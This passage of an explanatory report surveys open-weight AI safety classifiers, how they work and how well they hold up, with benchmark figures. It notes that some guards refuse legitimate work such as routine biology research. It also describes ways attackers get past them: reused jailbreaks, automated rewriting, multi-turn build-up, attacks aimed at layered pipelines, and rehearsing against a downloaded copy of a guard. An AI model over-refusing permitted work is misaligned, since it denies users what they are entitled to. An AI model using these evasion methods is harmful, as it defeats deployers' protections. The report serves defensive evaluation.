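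But developers don't have to follow this advice. Thinking Machines Lab "would encourage" them to add classifiers, especially in consumer products, but it publishes Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard permissive licence that doesn't require them to. Anyone who deploys the model without classifiers is running the weights alone, whether or not the releaser intended it. Anthropic also relies heavily on classifiers outside the model for Fable 5, but it gives the version without them only to partners it has vetted, whereas a releaser of open weights gives everyone the unprotected version. Inkling is much less capable than Mythos 5, so less is at stake for now.

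A developer's own service may not be much safer, either. Struppek and colleagues' attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded through the company's official service, whatever filters it had. Agarwal found that Moonshot does filter its own service for Kimi K3, so Moonshot can more fairly say that it designed its weights to work behind filters.

Thinking Machines Lab also describes Inkling's weaknesses as those of any open-weight model, but in its own results, open models score from 36.0% to 78.0% on the same adversarial prompts. A classifier added to the more resistant model has far fewer harmful answers to catch.

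### Competition rewards capability and speed

Outsiders have inferred this explanation from what companies publish and when. Cisco read the technical reports for the eight models it attacked in 2025. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps against malicious fine-tuning, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security. Cisco infers that companies such as Meta and Mistral prioritise capability and leave the defences to the deployer. The pattern is suggestive, but eight models are too few to confirm it. Meta described safety work, yet Cisco's attacks still succeeded in 87% of its longer conversations with Meta's model. Companies can also do safety work without publishing it.

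In an opinion article, Özcan and colleagues write that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Within weeks of its release, they note, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have done such tests privately, but a developer that spends an extra month on safety can see that its rivals don't have to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, warns that safeguards may go underused unless developers have stronger incentives to build them.

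Anthropic says that perfecting the biology classifier before launch would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it released the model with a crude classifier and improved the classifier later. A developer that releases open weights can't count on later fixes reaching everyone, so it has to get the balance between helpfulness and resistance to misuse right before publication. Under time pressure it may well err towards helpfulness, since customers notice a needless refusal immediately and may never learn that a jailbreak works.

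Some companies advertise that a model doesn't refuse requests. Fireworks AI, which runs open models for paying customers, advertises in *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* that the model refused none of 840 security tasks and cost half as much per solved task as the top scorer in its tests. This is marketing, and much of the demand comes from people doing legitimate security work, but it shows that a host expects low refusal rates to attract buyers.

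Competition can also favour safety. Thinking Machines Lab advertises Inkling as having the strongest built-in safeguards of the open models it compared on FORTRESS, which suggests that customers care about safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai was responding more to the model's dangerous abilities than to jailbreaks, but it accepted a delay that some rivals would have avoided.

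Struppek and colleagues attacked V4 Pro by reusing a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model, which is perhaps the best evidence that weak resistance is partly due to neglect. Training a model to resist one known prompt wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it should barely reduce helpfulness, and no legitimate product depends on that prompt working. DeepSeek may not have known about the prompt. If it did, fixing the problem probably wasn't a priority.

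## How do external input and output classifiers work?

Most of the classifiers that releasers recommend are language models, usually much smaller than the model they guard. A deployer can run one on the main model's input, one on its output, or both, and ordinary software then acts on the results.

### One request through a guarded system

Suppose a farm-supply company runs an open-weight model behind its website's help chat, and a customer asks how poisonous a certain pesticide is to people. The company's software first sends the question to an input classifier, which returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a score and a category of harm. The software then determines how to handle the request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open-weight input classifier from the American company Astroware AI, lists the usual options: allow the request, block it, ask the customer to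 clarify, pass it to a larger model, log it or send it to a human reviewer. The company might automatically block a clear request for help with hacking but have a person review a doubtful one about medical advice.

The pesticide question is reasonable, so the main model receives it and starts writing. An output classifier reads the answer, either as the model writes it or once it is complete. If the answer covers symptoms and safe handling, the customer gets it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), the report on Astroware's output classifier, describes how an answer to a question like this can turn, after several harmless paragraphs, into a method for making a dangerous chemical. In that case, the software can stop the answer, replace the rest with safe text, or let it finish and send it for review.

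No input classifier could have caught this, because nothing in the question was harmful. An input classifier also can't tell whether the main model will refuse a harmful request, which would leave nothing to block. But it can stop a request before the main model uses any computing time on it, and it can examine the adversarial prompt itself. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) uses "jailbreak" as a label for inputs only. If a jailbreak works, the answer's label depends on what it contains, such as violence or private information.

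Some answers are hard to judge without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used one classifier for the input and another that read the output alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers obtained harmful answers that looked innocent by themselves. The replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the request first and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. It uses about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, but testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt.

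Developers disagree about how strict the input check should be when an output check will follow. Some let borderline prompts through, assuming the model will answer responsibly, while others want to block them before they reach the model. The Qwen Team found that public test sets are less consistent about which prompts are unsafe than about which answers are. For the farm-supply company, a lenient input check and a stricter output check would probably annoy fewer customers.

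### Llama Guard and the list of categories

Meta set the pattern for these classifiers in December 2023 with Llama Guard. Developers could already screen chatbots with tools built for moderating online posts, but *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes several problems with them. The tools treated a person's question and an AI's answer alike, each enforced one fixed policy, and they ran only on their makers' servers.

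Inan and colleagues took the smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on inputs with four parts:

- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's
- a numbered list of harm categories, each describing what is and isn't acceptable
- the conversation
- the required format of the verdict

The classifier writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is fine, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Because the classifier is a language model, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a developer can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score.

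The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and other criminal planning. The training data was small by later standards. Inan and colleagues took 13,997 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, had a Llama model write answers that either complied or refused, and asked Meta's safety testers to label both the prompts and the answers. They kept a quarter of the examples for testing.

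A model trained this way could memorise the six categories and ignore the list it is given. To prevent that, the researchers randomly removed categories that an example didn't violate from the list. In other examples, they removed every violated category and changed the correct verdict to "safe". The model therefore had to learn that a request for illegal drugs counts as a violation only when the list mentions drugs. This lets a deployer substitute a different list, perhaps with two to four examples per category, without retraining the model.

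### Shieldstral and the single question

Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, answers one yes-or-no question at a time. The deployer supplies an instruction about context and strictness, a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content to judge. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues that no single set of categories can suit every product, because text that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool may be harmful on a mental-health platform.

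Before it picks a word, a language model gives every candidate a raw number called a logit, and a higher logit means a likelier word. Shieldstral uses only the logits for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no, and converts them into a score s between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 0.5 if they are equal, about 0.88 if "yes" is ahead by 2, and about 0.12 if "yes" is behind by 2. The standard setting flags anything that scores at least 0.5. Shieldstral produces a score in one pass through the model, but a deployer with ten separate rules has to ask ten questions or one vaguer one, while Llama Guard checks its whole list at once.

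A classifier that accepts any question is useful only if it answers the one asked, rather than flagging any unpleasant text. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained a classifier to do this by pairing the same text with different questions. One text encourages someone to burn down a building while people sleep inside. The correct answer is "yes" if the question is about encouraging violence, but "no" if it is about a neighbouring category. The researchers also took examples from publicly available safety datasets and converted their conflicting labels into questions. The full training set has about 54 million examples.

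Calvi and colleagues measured how much the paired examples helped, using policies they had designed separately from the training categories. Without safety training, the underlying model flagged nothing. After training on public data alone, it caught 46% of the violations, and 91% of its flags were correct. Adding the paired examples, which another model had written to separate similar categories, raised the share caught to 95% but lowered the share of correct flags to 76%. The final version, which blended the weights of several trained models, caught 86% of the violations, and 92% of its flags were correct.

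### gpt-oss-safeguard and the written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of content as input, and classifies the content under that policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples and never receive the policy behind the labels. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain a traditional classifier, but a deployer using gpt-oss-safeguard only has to edit the policy text. The policy doesn't have to be about danger. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, or a shopping site to find fake reviews.

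The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. A deployer can read the reasoning to see why a rule catches the wrong things, then reword the rule. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the two released models warns that the reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy. The reasoning can therefore offer clues about why the model reached its verdict, but it isn't a reliable record.

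In OpenAI's own test, the model judged each item under several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if every verdict matched the expert labels. The version with about 120 billion parameters got 46.3% of items right and the 20-billion version got 43.6%, slightly above the 43.2% of GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. For example, a classifier that was right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

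OpenAI acknowledges that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than a reasoning model, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, then checks that content with the slower reasoning model. Sometimes this check runs in the background so users don't have to wait, and OpenAI steps in if the check finds a problem. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

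### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic uses written rules earlier in the process, to generate a classifier's training examples. These rules, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, list both forbidden and permitted kinds of content, because a classifier that has learned only what to forbid tends to block too much. Their constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits content about high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbids content about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

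A language model without refusal training writes requests for each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, applying known jailbreak techniques, and having a model invent further attacks. They also add ordinary harmless text so the classifier learns what most conversations are like. If a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real cases. They still have to retrain the classifier, but it doesn't need a written policy or lengthy reasoning each time it runs.

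Anthropic has not released the weights of these classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies the method to an open-weight model, using a constitution of 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless requests that use the same vocabulary. For instance, an arsonist and a fire investigator might both ask about accelerants, so the word alone shouldn't trigger a block. Of the 1.26 million examples, 48% are harmless requests of this kind, 35% are harmful requests, and the rest are everyday requests.

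The harmful half of each pair also mattered. While developing HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues tried relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. This halved the false positive rate, but the share of harmful answers caught fell by 17 percentage points because the classifier had started to treat whole topics as safe.

### Stopping an answer midway

Llama Guard, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard classify finished text. Chat products usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so users either may read harmful text before it is classified or have to wait for the complete answer. HaloGuard 2.0 avoids this by scoring every token, a word or fragment of one. Lenin and colleagues built it from a small Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, replacing the part that writes text with a layer that outputs the probability that the answer so far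 is unsafe. It scores only the answer, using the user's question as context.

The classifier stops the answer if any one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold can catch a harmful answer only a few words long, and the lower one can catch an answer that gradually becomes harmful. Requiring two tokens in a row for the lower threshold prevents one moderately high score from ending a harmless answer. Once the classifier has flagged an answer, later tokens can't remove the flag.

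For training, the researchers marked where the harm begins in each unsafe answer. They labelled the tokens before that point safe and the rest unsafe, and gave extra weight to tokens near the boundary. Sharma and colleagues had instead trained Anthropic's output classifier to predict from each partial answer whether the whole answer would be harmful.

In HaloGuard's first training set, nearly 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well by using only the question and ignoring the answer. Lenin and colleagues checked for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but only one turned harmful partway through. The classifier stopped the harmful answer and allowed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. In nearly all the others, it stopped both or neither.

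To correct this, they generated 106,043 more answers, about half of them harmful, and had about half of the harmful ones start safely. They trained a copy of the classifier on these answers, then averaged its weights with the original's. In an earlier round of this work, the averaged version was more accurate overall than the corrected copy but caught only 47.6% of the answers that turned harmful midway, compared with 72.6% for the copy. The released classifier therefore gives up some of the ability it was designed for. Even when it stops a harmful answer, the user has already received any harmful text the model wrote before the stop. For the most dangerous subjects, Lenin and colleagues advise holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

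### Choosing a threshold

Any classifier that produces a score needs a threshold for flagging text. Raising the threshold blocks less harmless text but lets more harmful text through. If a deployer raises Shieldstral's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the logit for "yes" has to exceed the one for "no" by about 2.2 for text to be flagged. The right setting depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful request compared with turning away a legitimate user, which varies from product to product.

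The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested against attackers favoured robustness so heavily that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the next version, they set limits on false positives, then searched for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. That version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. It also had a different constitution and better training data, so the thresholds account for only part of the improvement.

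A classifier with a low false positive rate can still make mostly mistaken blocks, because harmful requests are rare. If a service receives one million requests and 1,000 are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests blocks 900 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only about 8% of its blocks are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 500 harmless requests, and about 64% of its blocks are correct.

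In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the false positive rate, then:

share of blocks that are correct = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

A false positive rate of 0.05% is achievable. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system in the background on a month of real Claude traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, including those it flagged correctly. It must have caught fewer harmful requests per million than the 900 caught in the imaginary service, since those alone would be 0.09% of traffic. The system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people request. If just 100 requests in a million were harmful, a classifier with the same 90% catch rate and a 0.05% false positive rate would be right in only about 15% of its blocks.

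The same arithmetic makes published test scores hard to apply to a real product. Across six public test sets, HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless answers. At that rate it would block about 143,000 harmless items in the example. The real figure should be much lower because ordinary conversations contain far fewer borderline cases than these test sets, but a deployer can measure it only by running the classifier on its own traffic. Similarly, a Shieldstral score of 0.8 does not mean that a flagged message has an 80% chance of being harmful. Mistral describes the scores as calibrated, but harmful examples were probably much more common in the training data than in most products.

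When most flags are wrong, it makes sense to check again before blocking. Cunningham and colleagues' system first runs a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more computing power, and the system then combines the two scores. A false alarm from the probe uses a little computing time, and the user never notices it.

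Probes need very little extra computation because they reuse what the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer can build one for an open-weight model but not for a closed one, and someone still has to train it for that particular model.

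### What a deployer has to choose

Deployers can download all of the classifiers in the table below.

| Classifier | Parameters | Policy | Result | Can stop an answer midway | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 7 billion | Category list that the deployer can replace | Safe or unsafe, with categories | No | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Fixed, with strict and loose settings | Safe, controversial or unsafe | One version can | No |
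| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | Deployer's written policy | Verdict with reasoning | No | No |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Deployer's question | Score from 0 to 1 | No | Yes |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | Fixed | Score for each token | Yes | No |

A classifier's size and delay matter most in live chat. Shieldstral runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. HaloGuard 2.0 can check 64 answers at once on a data-centre chip, taking about 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer. It can also score one token while the main model produces the next. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model, though their successors added considerably less. Larger classifiers tend to be more accurate. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard beat Shieldstral on Mistral's test of unfamiliar policies, but it had to write a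 long chain of reasoning for every item.

A deployer who picks a classifier with a fixed policy accepts its maker's view of what is harmful. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, counts a rude answer as safe if it gives no harmful help. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which the deployer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team compared the two modes using F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much harmful material a classifier catches with how many of its flags are right. On one public set of prompts, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, because the test makers' standards differed. A custom policy avoids this mismatch, but someone has to write and test it, so a small company that would never do that is better off with a sensible fixed policy.

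Classifiers are less accurate in some languages than in others. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but nearly half of its training data is in Chinese or English. WildGuard, an older open classifier, had an F1 score of 93.9 on English prompts in one test and 17.3 on Arabic ones. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 does much better, but it still missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. A deployer serving Hindi speakers would be misled by the English figure or by an average across languages.

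A text-only classifier doesn't check the images that users upload. Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral with separate questions about the image, the accompanying text and the two together. They labelled a combination unsafe if either part was unsafe alone. Under that rule, a harmless photograph with a harmless caption counts as safe even if together they make a threat, so deployers should test such cases separately.

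Conversation history matters because attacks spread over several messages succeeded far more often than single prompts in Cisco's tests. A classifier that receives only the latest message can miss a request that the user builds up gradually. Llama Guard accepts whole conversations, but Inan and colleagues built its training data from only the first messages of conversations. HaloGuard 2.0 does not yet score conversations as a whole. *LLaVAShield* (2025) describes a classifier for long exchanges that include images. It rates the user's and the AI's sides separately, using the policies the deployer has switched on. Longer histories take more computing power and may exceed the text length a classifier was trained on.

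Classifiers have more trouble catching harm done by agents, because an agent can do damage through a tool without writing anything harmful in its answer. It also reads web pages and documents that may contain hidden instructions from a third party. HaloGuard 2.0 doesn't examine tool calls or retrieved documents unless their text appears in the answer. A deployer could ask Shieldstral whether a proposed tool call would, say, delete customer records, but Mistral tested Shieldstral on prompts, answers and images, so its accuracy on such questions is unknown. Many harmful commands also look exactly like legitimate ones, as with the hacking tasks that Kimi K3 attempted without any jailbreak. Denying a company's help-chat agent permission to delete records is simpler and more dependable than trying to recognise every harmful deletion.

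## How much protection do the classifiers give?

The most direct way to find out what a filter adds is to run the same model with and without it. DeepSeek did this for R1, the open-weight reasoning model it released in January 2025, and published the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which appeared in *Nature* that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and the team added details about its safety in response to the reviewers.

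### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek's official service has what the company calls a risk control system. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If any match, it sends the message and R1's answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven written safety standards. These cover subjects such as illegal activity, privacy and profanity, and the first requires V3 to watch for signs that the user has manipulated the model. V3 writes a short analysis and lists any standards the answer violates, which the service uses to decide whether to withdraw the exchange. An exchange that matches no keyword never reaches V3, so the filter depends heavily on the list.

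| Test | Measure | R1 alone | R1 with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Safety score | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| Average of six public benchmarks | Safety score | 85.9 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek's own questions | Unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek's own questions | Rejections | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Own questions with jailbreaks added | Unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Own questions with jailbreaks added | Rejections | 1.9% | 87.3% |
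| Own questions in 50 languages | Safety score | 74.2 | 85.9 |

HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, is the only one of the six public benchmarks with separate scores for the two set-ups, so it accounts for the whole difference in the average. R1 has a single score on each of the others: 97.5 on Simple Safety Tests, 96.6 on BBQ (which tests for bias), 96.2 on Anthropic Red Team, 95.3 on XSTest and 94.8 on Do-Not-Answer. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so some of the improvement probably comes from blocking lyrics rather than dangerous content.

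DeepSeek's own test has 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each response as a safe answer, an unsafe answer or a rejection. The filter cut unsafe answers by about 17 percentage points and raised rejections by about 22, so safe answers fell from 69% to 64%. Roughly a quarter of the extra rejections therefore replaced safe answers. Every question was on a sensitive subject, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter would interrupt an ordinary conversation.

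The 50-language score is less impressive than it looks, because a system that rejected every question would score 80 out of 100. DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 alone scores below 80, and R1 with the filter scores about 86.

The filter had its largest effect in the jailbreak test. DeepSeek combined its questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates, and the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%. With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than OpenAI's o1 (12.1%) or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.2%), though DeepSeek designed both the test and the filter. V3 does the filtering, yet it gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the same questions when it was the chatbot and had no filter. Checking a finished answer seems to be much easier than resisting a jailbreak prompt.

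Guarded R1 also gave unsafe answers less often with jailbreaks (4.3%) than without them (8.5%). The most likely explanation is that stock jailbreaks are conspicuous, so they set off the filter when a plainly worded question might not. If so, 4.3% is a good estimate of how often people would get unsafe answers by pasting in a jailbreak they found online. It is a much less reliable estimate for an attacker who adjusts the prompt until it gets past the filter, because nobody in this test did that. Struppek and colleagues' later attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro got past whatever filter the company's hosted service had.

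### Anthropic's system under sustained attack

The best published results come from Anthropic's two-stage system, in which a probe that uses little compute sends suspicious traffic to a full classifier. Cunningham and colleagues offered a bounty for successful attacks on the system while it was protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

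The attackers spent about 1,736 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. Attackers had found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, a rate that would give about four in 198,000 attempts. If the new system were no stronger, attackers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is therefore probably stronger, but the bounty results alone are not enough to be sure.

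The result also depends on who is searching for attacks. Bounty hunters failed to find an attack that worked on all eight questions against the previous version, which had two stages but no probe. Experts outside the bounty then found some with automated tools and a lot of effort.

The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and the first-generation design flagged 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues measured the two side by side. Anthropic instead compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for the first generation, which is a much larger difference. The two versions in between flagged slightly less than the new system. The new system's main achievement is keeping refusals this low while using much less compute.

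The new system uses about 40 times less computation than a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and about 29 times less than the older pair of classifiers. That pair added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model, so the new system would add a little under 1%, which gives a company little reason to leave it off.

### What a small deployer can copy

Suppose a bank wants similar protection for a customer chat built on an open-weight model. It can't download Anthropic's classifiers, and it has no bounty programme, no collection of thousands of recorded attacks to test against, and far less traffic to set its thresholds with. Even a perfect copy of the classifiers would be of limited use, because they cover weapons of mass destruction and hostile customers are more likely to want help with fraud.

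The bank can borrow the two-stage design, and it could train a probe on its own open-weight model. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and that using more than about a quarter of their training examples didn't improve the probe. However, they had plenty of examples, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did.

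DeepSeek's filter is easier to imitate because its reviewer is an ordinary chat model, V3, following instructions that the paper prints in full. A developer can replace the standards in those instructions with its own. But V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as Mistral's Shieldstral, so a small company would probably have to pay a host to run it. Many will choose a small guard model instead, and those have done worse in independent tests.

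### Small guards against a persistent attacker

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested two filters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. OpenAI's moderation service checked both the requests and the answers, while Llama Guard 3 read them together. In the automated attack they used, another AI model keeps rewriting a harmful request in response to the target's replies. The attack succeeded on 88 of 100 requests without a filter and on more than half with either filter. The moderation service also made the system refuse noticeably more harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

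The attacker had up to 45 tries at each request and needed only one to succeed. If the tries were independent, a 50% success rate per request would mean that each try had about a 1.5% chance of success, but the attacking model learned from its failures. Yeo and colleagues had some reason to present classifiers unfavourably, because they were promoting a competing defence, which trains the model to work out what the user wants before it answers.

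### Biology that doesn't look dangerous

LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, ran a different kind of test a few days after Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes how the company tested six open guard models on 40 routine research tasks and 33 red-team tasks, which are fictional scenarios that resemble normal research but conceal a biological hazard. Both sets came from the benchmark in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026). Each model classified every task three times, with the data files pasted into the text, and LatchBio used the majority verdict.

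Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the 33 red-team tasks, more than any other guard, but it also refused 55% of the 40 routine tasks. It judged about 58% of all 73 tasks correctly, compared with 55% for a guard that never flagged anything. Nvidia's Nemotron allowed 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the red-team tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which had a written biosecurity policy to follow, caught 8 red-team tasks and refused 11 routine ones.

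Shieldstral had the same policy, and its scores were slightly worse than chance at telling red-team tasks from routine ones. Given a random task of each kind, it would score the red-team task as more dangerous only about 41% of the time. Lowering the threshold can't fix that. At the strictest setting LatchBio reports, Shieldstral caught 24% of the threats and refused more than half of the legitimate work.

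The guards' reasons suggest that they were reacting to vocabulary. Five of the six refused a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and four refused an Ebola diagnostic test. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to routine research and 3 times to actual threats. It flagged most of the threats as misuse of a code interpreter, perhaps because they contained scripts or sequence files.

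This test was very hard for these models because most were trained to screen conversations, and LatchBio gave them long stretches of genetic code. That input made one guard print nonsense instead of a verdict. The red-team tasks also hid the hazard in technical detail, so a guard needed expertise to notice it. Hosted models had trouble with the benchmark too. Across 16 set-ups, Wintermute and colleagues found that they refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team ones. A company offering an AI assistant to laboratories therefore can't rely on a general-purpose guard alone for biosecurity, though open guards may still catch a crude request for a weapon.

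### Why two layers may be little better than one

Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% only if their errors are independent, meaning that the second guard is as good at catching the requests the first one missed as it is at catching any others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which enough independent safeguards reduce the chance that all of them fail to one in ten billion.

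Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are in Hindi, and that two guards catch everything in English and nothing in Hindi. Each misses 10%, and together they also miss 10%, because they miss the same requests. Real guards fall somewhere between this and full independence. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

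When each classifier misses 10%, the square root is 0.09. The pair then misses 1% if the correlation is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested pairs of checks on AI agents' actions, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A list of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, more than either judge, but a judge and the rules together missed only 1.3%, close to what independence predicts. A worse classifier can therefore be the better one to add if it makes different mistakes. However, nobody in this experiment was trying to evade the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

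Buying classifiers from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. Some requests are also harder for any classifier to recognise. Combining different methods seems more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less about which jailbreaks were harmful than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together.

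*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna, an old and weakly protected open-weight model. The stack included an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes, a cautious system message and several statistical checks on the prompt. An automated attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards and 3% of the time with the guard model alone. Each of the other six alone left the rate between 65% and 75%.

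All seven safeguards together reduced the rate to about 2%, but the improvement over the guard model alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The combination refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the guard model alone and 8% with no safeguards. It also refused 23 of the 100 prompts that every safeguard had let through when used alone, because some safeguards change the text that others then check. For this deployer, the six safeguards beyond the guard model would have added almost no safety and made the product close to useless.

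Testing the layers separately also made the stack look stronger than it was. Without the guard model, the separate results predicted that attacks would succeed on 47% of requests, but when the researchers attacked the six assembled layers directly, 57% succeeded. The guard model's own 3% also depended on the kind of attack, since a second kind got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the effort. Counting blocked prompts can be just as misleading. On a Llama model that was already hard to jailbreak, one probe blocked 514 of 800 adversarial prompts but made almost no difference to how many succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

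Attackers who target the layers do better still. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered pipeline from open-weight models. It stopped an ordinary attack every time, but an attack aimed at the layers succeeded on 71% of requests.

### Practising on a downloaded guard

Anthropic's bounty hunters had to send all 198,000 of their attempts to Anthropic. But if the bank's chat uses a published model with a published guard, an attacker can download both, build a copy of the system, and test attacks on it for weeks without the bank knowing. The first message the bank receives may then be one that already works.

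The attacker's copy doesn't have to be exact. McKenzie and colleagues also developed an attack entirely on a stand-in pipeline, then used it on the real target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. The bank would therefore gain something by not disclosing which guard it uses, but it shouldn't rely on secrecy. Changing the guard is probably better. The bank could fine-tune it on examples from its own chat, write its own policy, or add a private classifier whose mistakes an attacker can't study in advance. These changes would make the attacker's copy less accurate, though the 33% result suggests that some attacks would still work on the real system.

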